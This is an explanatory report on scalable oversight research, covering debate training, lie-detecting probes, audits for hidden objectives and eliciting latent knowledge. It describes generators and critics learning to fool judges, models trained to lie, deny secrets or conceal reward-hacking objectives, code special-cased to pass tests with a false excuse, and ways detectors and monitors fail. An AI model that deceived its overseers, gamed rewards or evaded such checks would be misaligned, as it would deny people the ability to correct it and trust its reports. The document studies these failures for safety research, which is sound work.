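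MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The following invented example uses 100 answers, 70 of them correct. The last column shows how much more often the judge approves correct answers than wrong ones.

| State of the judge | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | MCC | Difference in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.61 | 60 points |
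| After the generator learns to fool it | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.27 | 10 points |
| After the critic learns to fool it | 20 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0.33 | 29 points |

In the second row, the generator's reward has risen from 0.72 to 0.97 although the answers are no better. Something similar happened in the runs without a critic: reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A laboratory that has no correct answers to check against cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method that stays accurate if training continues past that point. Comparing peak accuracy with and without a critic therefore understates how useful debate would be in practice.

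These results depended on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic's replies grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. All three limits worked, although a critic with 150 words sometimes dominated. But a limit can also exclude a good argument. If the overtime error in the manager's payroll program comes from an interaction between three files, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain it.

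When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to short replies, hacking began sooner. Letting the generator rebut the critique then raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal with the normal judge didn't improve accuracy. The researchers also told the generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a fairly mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead might not stop misleading so readily.

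A side experiment used correct labels to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned reasonably well when it had to classify solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. So the model could often tell that a solution was wrong but had trouble convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to shift.

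The capability gap between the model and its judge stayed small. By the end, the model was about eight points better at solving the problems, a much smaller gap than the one between the manager and a system that writes forty thousand lines of code.

### Better answers with a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment of similar design, which used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the debater and an easier set of maths problems. Answers improved there as well. With a much weaker judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results of debate fell between those of training without a critic and training on correct labels, as the experimenters had hoped. But the judge rejected more and more correct answers as training went on. The critic was rewarded only for getting answers rejected, and it spoke last. These results come from a single random seed.

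According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, so the experimenters handicapped it by cutting its reasoning short. That may explain part of the difference. But Google DeepMind's critic had the same one-sided incentive and also spoke last in the main runs, so the word limits and the stronger judge probably did more to keep the verdicts steady.

Answers can improve even under a judge who rejects most of the correct ones. This kind of training compares several answers to the same problem, so the model can learn as long as correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones. In the table, the judge misled by the critic still separates the two by 29 points, while the judge misled by the generator separates them by only 10. The direction of the errors also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that wrongly rejecting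 a good answer only withholds a reward.

A laboratory that discards both critic and judge after training can therefore count better answers as a success, even if the judge has become worse. Kenton and colleagues take this view of the critic, which their scheme allows to lie as long as the first answer comes out right. But if the critic keeps improving until the judge rejects everything, correct answers no longer receive more reward than wrong ones, and the model stops learning. On real tasks, where nobody has the correct answers, the laboratory would see only that the judge was approving fewer answers. It could not tell whether the answers were getting worse or the critic was getting better at persuading the judge to reject them.

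Some plans also need the judge after training. UK AISI sketches a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for an AI that does research. Debates over the AI's answers and actions continue during deployment, and people use a finished paper only if it survives several debates. The judge in the table's last row approves a correct answer 29% of the time. If its verdicts were independent, a correct paper would survive three debates only about 2% of the time. A laboratory with such a plan would have to count the Qwen result as a failure unless it could repair the judge.

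### Whether the critic needs training

If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, a laboratory could avoid teaching the critic to fool the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked into this with a cheap substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model then scored the exchanges. The researchers imitated a better-trained debater by picking its high-scoring texts more often, a method known as best-of-*n*: draw *n* texts at random and keep the one with the highest score. If there are *N* texts, the chance of keeping the one ranked *r* from the bottom is

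(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection instead of 2%. Critiques are ranked in reverse, because a critique succeeds when the judge gives a low score.

The main test used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. In programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the best critiques barely changed accuracy further in any subject. A rebuttal round helped in programming and puzzles but hurt in formal proofs.

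In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the generator. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-*n* chooses among texts about one question, so unlike reinforcement learning, it cannot find a pattern that fools the judge on every question. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning finds such patterns easily. When the Google DeepMind team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge generalised to new problems better than mathematical ability did. A generator may need to train on many questions to find such a pattern, and a fixed critic cannot adapt once it does.

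Arcadia Alignment calls its answer inconclusive. The sample was small, and the estimates became noisier as the researchers selected critiques more strongly. The judge also had to score without reasoning first, and the debaters had no private reasoning. A null result on critic training is weak evidence against debate, since adding even an untrained critic improved the answers in two of the three subjects.

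### Flaws that neither debater can find

Training a critic harder helps only if the critic can find the flaw in an argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a class of false arguments whose flaws the critic cannot find, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong.

In a small version with prime numbers, a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor no larger than 89, so the debater splits the claim into two smaller ones, that there is no factor from 2 to 44 and that there is none from 45 to 89. The second is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97, and an honest opponent can soon find the 83. For a number hundreds of digits long, a quick test can still show that it is not prime, but finding a factor may take more computation than either debater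 has. The honest debater then knows that one of the two claims must be false but cannot tell which. If they pick one and split it again, they have to guess again, and the claim that finally reaches the judge is almost always true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that this argument would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain why it is suspicious. But they saw the same pattern when people debated physics problems in ordinary language. Honest arguments there could also be long and depend on every step, so the judge could not tell them from dishonest ones. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says that it probably contains a mistake, and neither can point to it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust debate only for arguments that are short enough, or robust enough, for random checks to expose a false one. If the payroll program needs all 400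 of its parts to work and one is faulty, checking ten parts at random would find the fault 2.5% of the time.

This failure would be a stronger reason to work on eliciting latent knowledge than judge hacking would be. The debaters know that the conclusion is false but cannot prove it, so a truthful answer to a direct question would be enough. Barnes and Christiano suggest that for decisions without short or robust arguments, people may have to find ways to trust what a model has learned from its data.

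### A protocol for hidden flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

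Suppose the prover says that all 400 parts of the payroll program work, and the estimator suspects a bug but can't find it. The estimator can give each part a probability of working somewhat below one. To gain anything, the prover must bet against one of these probabilities. If it doesn't know where the bug is either, its bets do no better than chance, so it gains nothing on average by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can find suitable probabilities with computation comparable to the prover's.

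Some honest arguments also lose under this protocol. Suppose the program is sound, but the estimator gives each of the 400 parts a 99% chance of working, independently of the others. The estimated chance that they all work is then 0.99^400, or about 2%. To win, an honest prover needs a "stable" argument (the paper's term), meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. For example, the prover might offer many overlapping tests, so that no single one is essential. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which the researchers have since corrected.

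Responding to Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the same work, Barnes said she admired the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said it was always possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that look similar. Irving agreed. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often real questions have stable arguments.

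In October 2026, some of the same researchers worked out how much more checking fragile arguments require, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their protocol, the opponent can either win by showing that the prover's argument is too fragile or pick one of the smaller claims at random to examine further. Suppose a conclusion holds if most published papers support it, and the prover says two-thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, at most half do, so the prover has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the alleged two-thirds has at least a (1/6) / (2/3), or 1/4, chance of picking one of these. But if the prover says 50 papers out of 99 support the conclusion, a single misdescribed paper could overturn it, and the opponent may have to check all 50.

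Li and colleagues measure fragility by a number ρ, which is 4 in the first case. If every round of a debate has this fragility, an opponent who cannot see the flaw needs about ρ^*d* attempts to find it in *d* rounds. With 99 papers at every step and three rounds, that is on the order of 64 attempts, whereas checking every branch would take 970,299. For a program whose 400 parts must all work, ρ is 400, so the method saves nothing. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only the answers it gives. More work on the debate rules alone will therefore not solve the problem of fragile arguments.

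Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long texts. Larger models judged the final claims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. The larger models did not learn reliably either.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can teach, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence can't distinguish such a mismatch from a lack of scale. In the sample debate they print, from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims have little connection to the original one, and the estimator answers close to 50% even though it can see the text. In the main experiment, they updated the prover only every fifth round, for at most 100 rounds. The game can't measure anything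 until the model can split a claim sensibly. They acknowledge that the result does not refute the protocol, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

### When debate training would count as a failure

A laboratory could choose two signs of failure in advance. The first is that debate produces worse answers than training without a critic, given the same judge and computing budget. A shortfall of two points would be a reasonable threshold, since the gain at Google DeepMind was that size. The laboratory should run each version at least three times and choose the stopping point without looking at correct labels, as it would have to on real tasks. The second sign is that the judge no longer tracks the truth, for example if it approves correct answers less than ten points more often than wrong ones. This threshold is also arbitrary, but it would allow a harsh judge whose verdicts still carried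 information. A laboratory that needs the judge during deployment should also limit how many correct answers the judge may reject.

Either sign should count only if it persists after repairs to the protocol. A laboratory that had stopped at the first runs, before word limits were added, would have recorded a collapse. Besides word limits and rebuttals, a laboratory could penalise critics for false objections, have both sides make their final statements at the same time, or use a better judge. If each repair stops one kind of judge hacking but further training produces another, the failure has persisted.

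The result should also persist or grow worse as the gap in ability widens. Testing this would require training at least three models of increasing ability against one judge, and separately trying several judges with one model. Wang found that better judges were harder to fool thoroughly, but in two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner. The twelve pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of the gap. In nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model, so the case that matters most for oversight, a judge smaller than the model, remains almost untested. At least one set of tasks should contain planted flaws that the debaters cannot easily locate, since the obfuscated arguments problem may never appear in competition maths.

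Nobody has shown a failure of this kind. The strongest evidence is against it, though that evidence covers only one type of task and one small gap. The Qwen experiment comes closest to showing the second sign, but it used a single random seed and an unrepaired protocol, and its answers improved. If repaired versions did fail through judge hacking, the laboratory would have a reason to leave debate but not yet a reason to choose interpretability, because using a detector during training would also reward the model for evading it.

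## Interpretability-based oversight as a destination

Interpretability-based oversight means using tools that read a model's activations to train the model, monitor it in use, or audit the finished model before release. A monitor flags suspicious answers as they appear, while an audit looks for hidden goals and habits. These uses need different degrees of reliability. A false alarm from a monitor takes someone a few minutes to check, and an audit can succeed on a single good lead that people then confirm by other means. Training needs more reliability, because a tool that supplies the training signal repeats its mistakes across thousands of labels.

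Each job also has an easier alternative, which is to have another model read the text. Debate gets credit only when it outperforms a judge working alone. Interpretability should likewise get credit only when activations reveal something that a careful reader of the text would miss.

### Amodei's case for urgency and Nanda's doubts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist, which may be informative but is obviously unreliable. He wanted the equivalent of a brain scan for models, which would find faults such as tendencies to lie or seek power, and said he would bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses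 in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that could reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued against relying on such a scan the following month, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), although he had once shared the hope. He agrees that a clever enough system could fake good behaviour, but he thinks people who stress this flaw in text-based methods tend to overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. Its tools introduce errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception inside a model can't be sure they didn't miss it. He expects neither approach to give highly reliable protection against superintelligence without a breakthrough. Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer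 of defence among several, because its errors should differ from those of other methods. It would probably not be his first choice for powerful systems short of superintelligence, since having another model read a system's written reasoning looks like an easier gain.

Nanda has remained sceptical. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin writes that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". In March 2026, Nanda co-wrote *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post about models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research, because he can't predict what they would find. That exception matters more now that AI agents have outdone people at finding weak-to-strong methods.

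The strongest reply to Nanda comes from a commenter on his post, who points out that companies work hard to make their products sound friendly, whereas researchers put much less work into how their test models talk. Text may therefore be a worse guide to a real product than experiments suggest, and activations a better one by comparison. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an example of misleading text. The team trained a model to write code that recognises its one test case, as the manager's payroll program does, and to add a dubious excuse. A weaker model accepted the code even after being warned to look for exactly this trick. A linear probe can't be persuaded by an excuse, though the team doesn't report whether one would have caught the code.

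### How a probe becomes a lie detector

To turn a probe into a lie detector, researchers need activations from when the model was lying and from when it was honest. They usually proceed in five steps:

1. They ask the model questions in a neutral way, to find out what it believes.
2. They ask again under instructions or pressure to lie. An answer that contradicts the neutral one gets the label "lie", and answers given under instructions to be honest supply the other group.
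3. They record the activations for each answer and fit the probe's weights to the labels.
4. They choose the score above which the detector will flag an answer, for example so that it flags 1% of ordinary conversations.
5. They test the detector on kinds of lie that were absent from its training data.

The labels can come from trivia or other questions with known answers, though the probe must then generalise to lies about software. They are also less certain than they look, because each one depends on what the model believes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight model families. When they had GPT-5 recheck the labels with full background information, about a quarter changed. A model that gives in to a user's opinion may have been unsure to begin with, and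 one playing a company spokesman may believe what it says while in the role.

The fourth step can also go wrong. An influential earlier study reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

### Lies on instruction and lies from training

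Cooney and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, compared four lie detectors:

- The Apollo probe learns from activations recorded while a model completes true and false statements under honest or deceptive instructions. It averages its score over the words of an answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the "yes" or "no". Its training data includes lies that the model then admits and lies that it then denies, so the probe cannot rely on the model's reply.
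- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". It doesn't use activations.
- The chain-of-thought judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the suspect's written reasoning and its answer.

The first test used prompts that led 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they knew. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between model capability and detector accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

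For the second test, the researchers trained 13 models to lie, all built on two closely related Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind acts on a secret belief that the user is a woman. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but if the user asks, it denies having any information about her gender. The researchers trained these models to mention the secret in their written reasoning, which gives some evidence that they believe what they deny. Many earlier test models lack such evidence and may have learned to give a false answer without believing otherwise.

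The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC depends on how the detector's scores rank the answers, not on the threshold.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
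| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's scores still carried some information about the trained lies (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold was in the wrong place. Researchers could move the threshold if they had labelled examples of the new lie, but a laboratory looking for a lie it doesn't know about has no such examples.

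Training wasn't the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same secret about gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored close to chance, so they seem to fail on this style of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably caused its drop.

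The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, far above the probes. But the researchers had kept only lies that showed in the written reasoning, which is what this judge reads. A fairer comparison is hard to make because experimenters need some way of detecting a lie, by showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says, before they can include it in the test.

Even on prompted lies, the probes aren't reliable enough to support strong claims. On one capable model, GLM 5.1, the best detector that ignored written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Suppose it flags 91% of lies and 9% of honest answers, and one assurance in a hundred is a lie. The chance that a flagged assurance is a lie is then

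(0.01 × 0.91) / (0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.09

So ten of every eleven alarms would be false. About one in a thousand of the assurances that the detector passes would be a lie, down from one in a hundred. Such a detector would be useful as a monitor if somebody could check the alarms with little effort. It would not let a laboratory say with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal, the kind of claim Cooney and colleagues think a safety argument would need. They consider such confidence far out of reach for current detectors, but think detectors could still contribute to a wider audit.

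### How far a reader of the text can get

Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had just lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without any training. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies with only a prompt.

These detectors learned from text, so the result doesn't show that probes would do as badly. But probes learn from the same sort of labels, so they may have the same problem. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each kind of lie. For example, training on one kind of false claim of inability helped them catch deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Some of the supposed lies may also have involved no concealment. In one set-up, a star marked the right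 answer in the worked examples, and the model then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it from the content of the question. If the model can't tell that the star influenced it, it has no hidden belief for a detector to find.

A competition in July 2026 compared text and internals more directly. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, they could question the suspect model and use a trusted judge with only 9 billion parameters. According to a retrospective by EleutherAI, an open-source research group that led the competition for most of the month, black-box methods worked much better than it had expected. Its black-box detector hides the suspect's reply and has the judge answer the question itself. The judge then rewrites the reply as a bare list of claims and decides whether the reply is honest, with the two options shown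 in both orders. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.926 over two datasets and three model families.

EleutherAI's white-box entry scored 0.945, but it was mostly the same text-based method with two extra signals. One came from asking the suspect model about its own reply and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The other was a linear probe, which the team used only when the suspect had used tools and the judge found no claims to check. On the harder of the two datasets, these additions raised average balanced accuracy from about 0.76 to 0.83. Probes were erratic by themselves. All five that EleutherAI examined after the competition gave lies lower scores than honest answers on at least one dataset.

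The judges in the text-based method apparently used their own knowledge to estimate what the suspect model knew, an advantage they would lose against a much more capable model. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer. The reply was a lie for the questions Gemma 3 could answer, but its wording gave no clue as to which those were. Three judges still identified the lies better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the small judge could answer a question itself was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

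That shortcut works for capital cities but fails for the manager's payroll program, where the judge doesn't know whether the overtime is right and can't guess whether the suspect knows. EleutherAI itself doubts that a judge weaker than its suspect would help once lies involve matters of judgement rather than facts the judge can recall. Judging from text therefore works better on lies that are relatively easy to check, but scalable oversight is meant for lies that are harder to check.

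### Lie detectors in preference labelling

The most developed proposal for using a probe in training applies it to the labels. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI tested a procedure with four steps:

1. They train a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model, using answers already labelled truthful or deceptive.
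2. The probe scores both answers in each pair of training examples, one truthful and one deceptive.
3. Any answer that the probe flags goes to an expensive, reliable labeller. The rest go to a cheap labeller who prefers a plausible lie to the truth.
4. The resulting preferences train a reward model, which then trains the original model. The probe plays no further part.

In the payroll case, the manager would be the cheap labeller and a senior programmer the expensive one. The experiment replaced people with fixed scores: 1 for a truthful answer, 2 for a lie that the probe missed and −1 for a lie that it flagged. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie beats it 12% of the time.

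The main result is that undetected deception clearly declined as Llama models got larger, whenever the probe flagged at least 80% of the lies in the training data. When it flagged 99%, the share of the final model's answers that were deceptive and escaped the probe fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier pattern.

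That trend is encouraging, but better detection explains only part of it. Before reinforcement learning, each model had been trained to imitate the preferred answers, and the larger models already lied less at that stage. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this helps explain why the final rate fell even though larger reward models were sometimes better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for lies. They also ran few experiments at the largest size. Even at 14%, about one answer in seven deceived the user without setting off the probe.

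The senior programmer also has to review many more honest answers if the probe and the model are trained on different datasets. At a setting that flags 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same dataset as the model wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that with probes trained on other datasets, the rates were between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. Another version of the procedure needs no expert because it rejects every flagged answer. It kept deception about as low, but the researchers did not measure how rejecting so many honest answers affects a model's other abilities.

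The study has no black-box baseline. Every lie in its dataset contradicts something in the conversation, and Hollinsworth and colleagues concede that a monitor reading the text would outperform the probe on this dataset. They show that a probe can improve labels when its training data fits the task, but not that a laboratory needs one to get this benefit.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Interpretability's best-known success in auditing dates from March 2025. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective, and FAR.AI's deception team notes that the team with only black-box access did not. Amodei cites the exercise as evidence that interpretability tools are useful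 in an investigation.

The exercise doesn't show that the tools found the objective in the model itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that in its earlier auditing games, interpretability tools succeeded by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. A company auditing its own model can also search its training data, but the harmful examples may be very rare, or no particular examples may be responsible.

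Anthropic therefore tried a tool that describes activations in words. One copy of a model writes the description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Without access to the training data, an auditor with this tool found a test model's hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other interpretability tools. The relative gain is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

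Anthropic has also used the tool in audits before release. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions suggested that Claude thought it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never wrote this down. They suggested the same in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, so the tool was probably picking up a real difference. This is the best evidence in these studies that interpretability can reveal something a reader of the text could not find. But nobody can check an individual description against the truth, and some descriptions invent details about the conversation. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

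*AuditBench* is a larger successor to the 2025 exercise, with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit the behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. With this tool, a helper model writes many fragments of text, and the model under investigation continues them outside the usual chat format.

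White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On models with the stronger kind, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. This is a bad sign, since a laboratory would most want to look inside a model when its behaviour is best hidden.

The investigator was part of the problem. One hidden behaviour, as in the payroll example, was writing special code for test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features. A low score in this experiment can therefore mean either that the evidence was missing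 or that the investigator, a fairly small model, couldn't use it.

The way test models are trained can distort the scores too. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 19 models with planted habits and found that the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, worked better on models that had kept their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Crude training may therefore make interpretability look worse than it would on a model with that knowledge intact. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on one narrow behaviour can make interpretability look better, because it can leave unusually clear traces in the activations.

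One way to avoid both problems is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd answers in real conversations, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated what a short function returns in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI predictor which edits would change the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including Anthropic's text descriptions, did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone. The result was the same with predictors from three companies.

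The finding is more convincing because Karvonen led the development of activation oracles, one of the tools that failed. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one caused the other. However, the test was quite different from an audit because Gemma wasn't hiding anything, so the transcript already contained much of what the predictor needed. The result is evidence against using these tools to explain ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence on whether they can uncover something a model is hiding.

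### The standards set for debate

Nearly all comparisons between detecting lies from a model's activations and detecting them from its text have used lies that a good reader could catch from common knowledge, the conversation or the model's written reasoning. A fairer test would hide this evidence from the reader while ensuring that the experimenters know the truth. For example, a tool could return a result that only the model sees, showing that the overtime calculation has failed, and the model could then assure the manager that it works. The judge would read only the assurance, while the probe would be applied to the model's activations. FAR.AI plans to move towards tests of this kind.

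Debate has also been tested under more training pressure, because Google DeepMind's debaters learned directly from the judge's verdicts. Cooney and colleagues did not train any model against their detectors. In the FAR.AI study, the probe affected training only through the labels, and the researchers limited how far each model could move from its starting behaviour. Neither result shows how reliable a detector would remain if its output were used directly as the reward.

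The trend with scale is favourable for prompted lies, but nobody has measured it for lies that models have been trained to tell. Measuring it would require training similar liars from at least three sizes of model, including some much larger than 27 billion parameters. A laboratory could decide beforehand that interpretability passes if activations add at least five points of balanced accuracy to the best text-based method on unfamiliar kinds of hidden lies. The gain would have to appear at every size and remain after the detector has been used to train the model. The five-point threshold is arbitrary, as it was for debate.

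A laboratory can use probes as monitors without waiting for that result. Probes take little compute to run, and even an unreliable one can draw attention to answers worth checking. But installing one takes only a few engineers, so their usefulness as monitors is a weak argument for moving ten researchers out of debate. A move on that scale would need to be justified by gains in auditing or training, where text-based tools have so far matched or beaten white-box ones in most direct comparisons.

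## Eliciting latent knowledge as a destination

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows, and a prompt or further training can serve as well as a probe. A lab can therefore move people to this work without committing to reading activations. The hard part is making sure that honesty learned on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

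The vault example that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021 shows why this is difficult. The system's predictor computes what will happen in the room, then turns that into predicted camera footage. Developers would add a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train the reporter on easy cases, such as a vault run by an AI weak enough that people understand everything it does and notice any clumsy attempt to fool the camera.

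Two different reporters would get all of those cases right. The direct translator puts the predictor's inferences about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and outputs that.

| What happens in the vault | Person's label: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
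| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera an old picture | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only the first two kinds of case, both reporters have the same loss, and ten times as many easy labels would not separate them. Adding cases of the third kind favors the human simulator, because people label them wrongly. If 50 of 10,000 labels are wrong in this way, training penalizes the direct translator on those 50 and the human simulator on none.

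The direct translator may also be harder to learn. The predictor may have nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond is in the vault". It might instead represent what occupies each point in space, so the translator would have to search those points and turn the result into a human answer. In the payroll case, the translator has to connect whatever the model represents about its code with the manager's idea of correct overtime, while the simulator only has to predict whether she would approve.

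The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that earned an honourable mention. The strategy uses two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers respond to what is actually happening. But a reporter might also earn that reward by responding to a hidden difference unrelated to the diamond.

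### The worst-case programme

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training produces the human simulator. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject the proposal, even if no real model is likely to work that way, because they want a method that does not depend on luck. Empirical researchers instead ask how often a method gets true answers from existing models. A method could fail the first test and still work on every model anyone builds, or it could do well on today's models even though a counterexample may exist.

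In 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Five years later there is no solution, and theorists at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have mostly moved on to more basic questions. They first turned to the approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which was to explain why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, and then flag any case where it makes the same prediction for a different reason. But ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives only its author's views, reported in June 2026 that nobody had turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the approach was mostly on hold.

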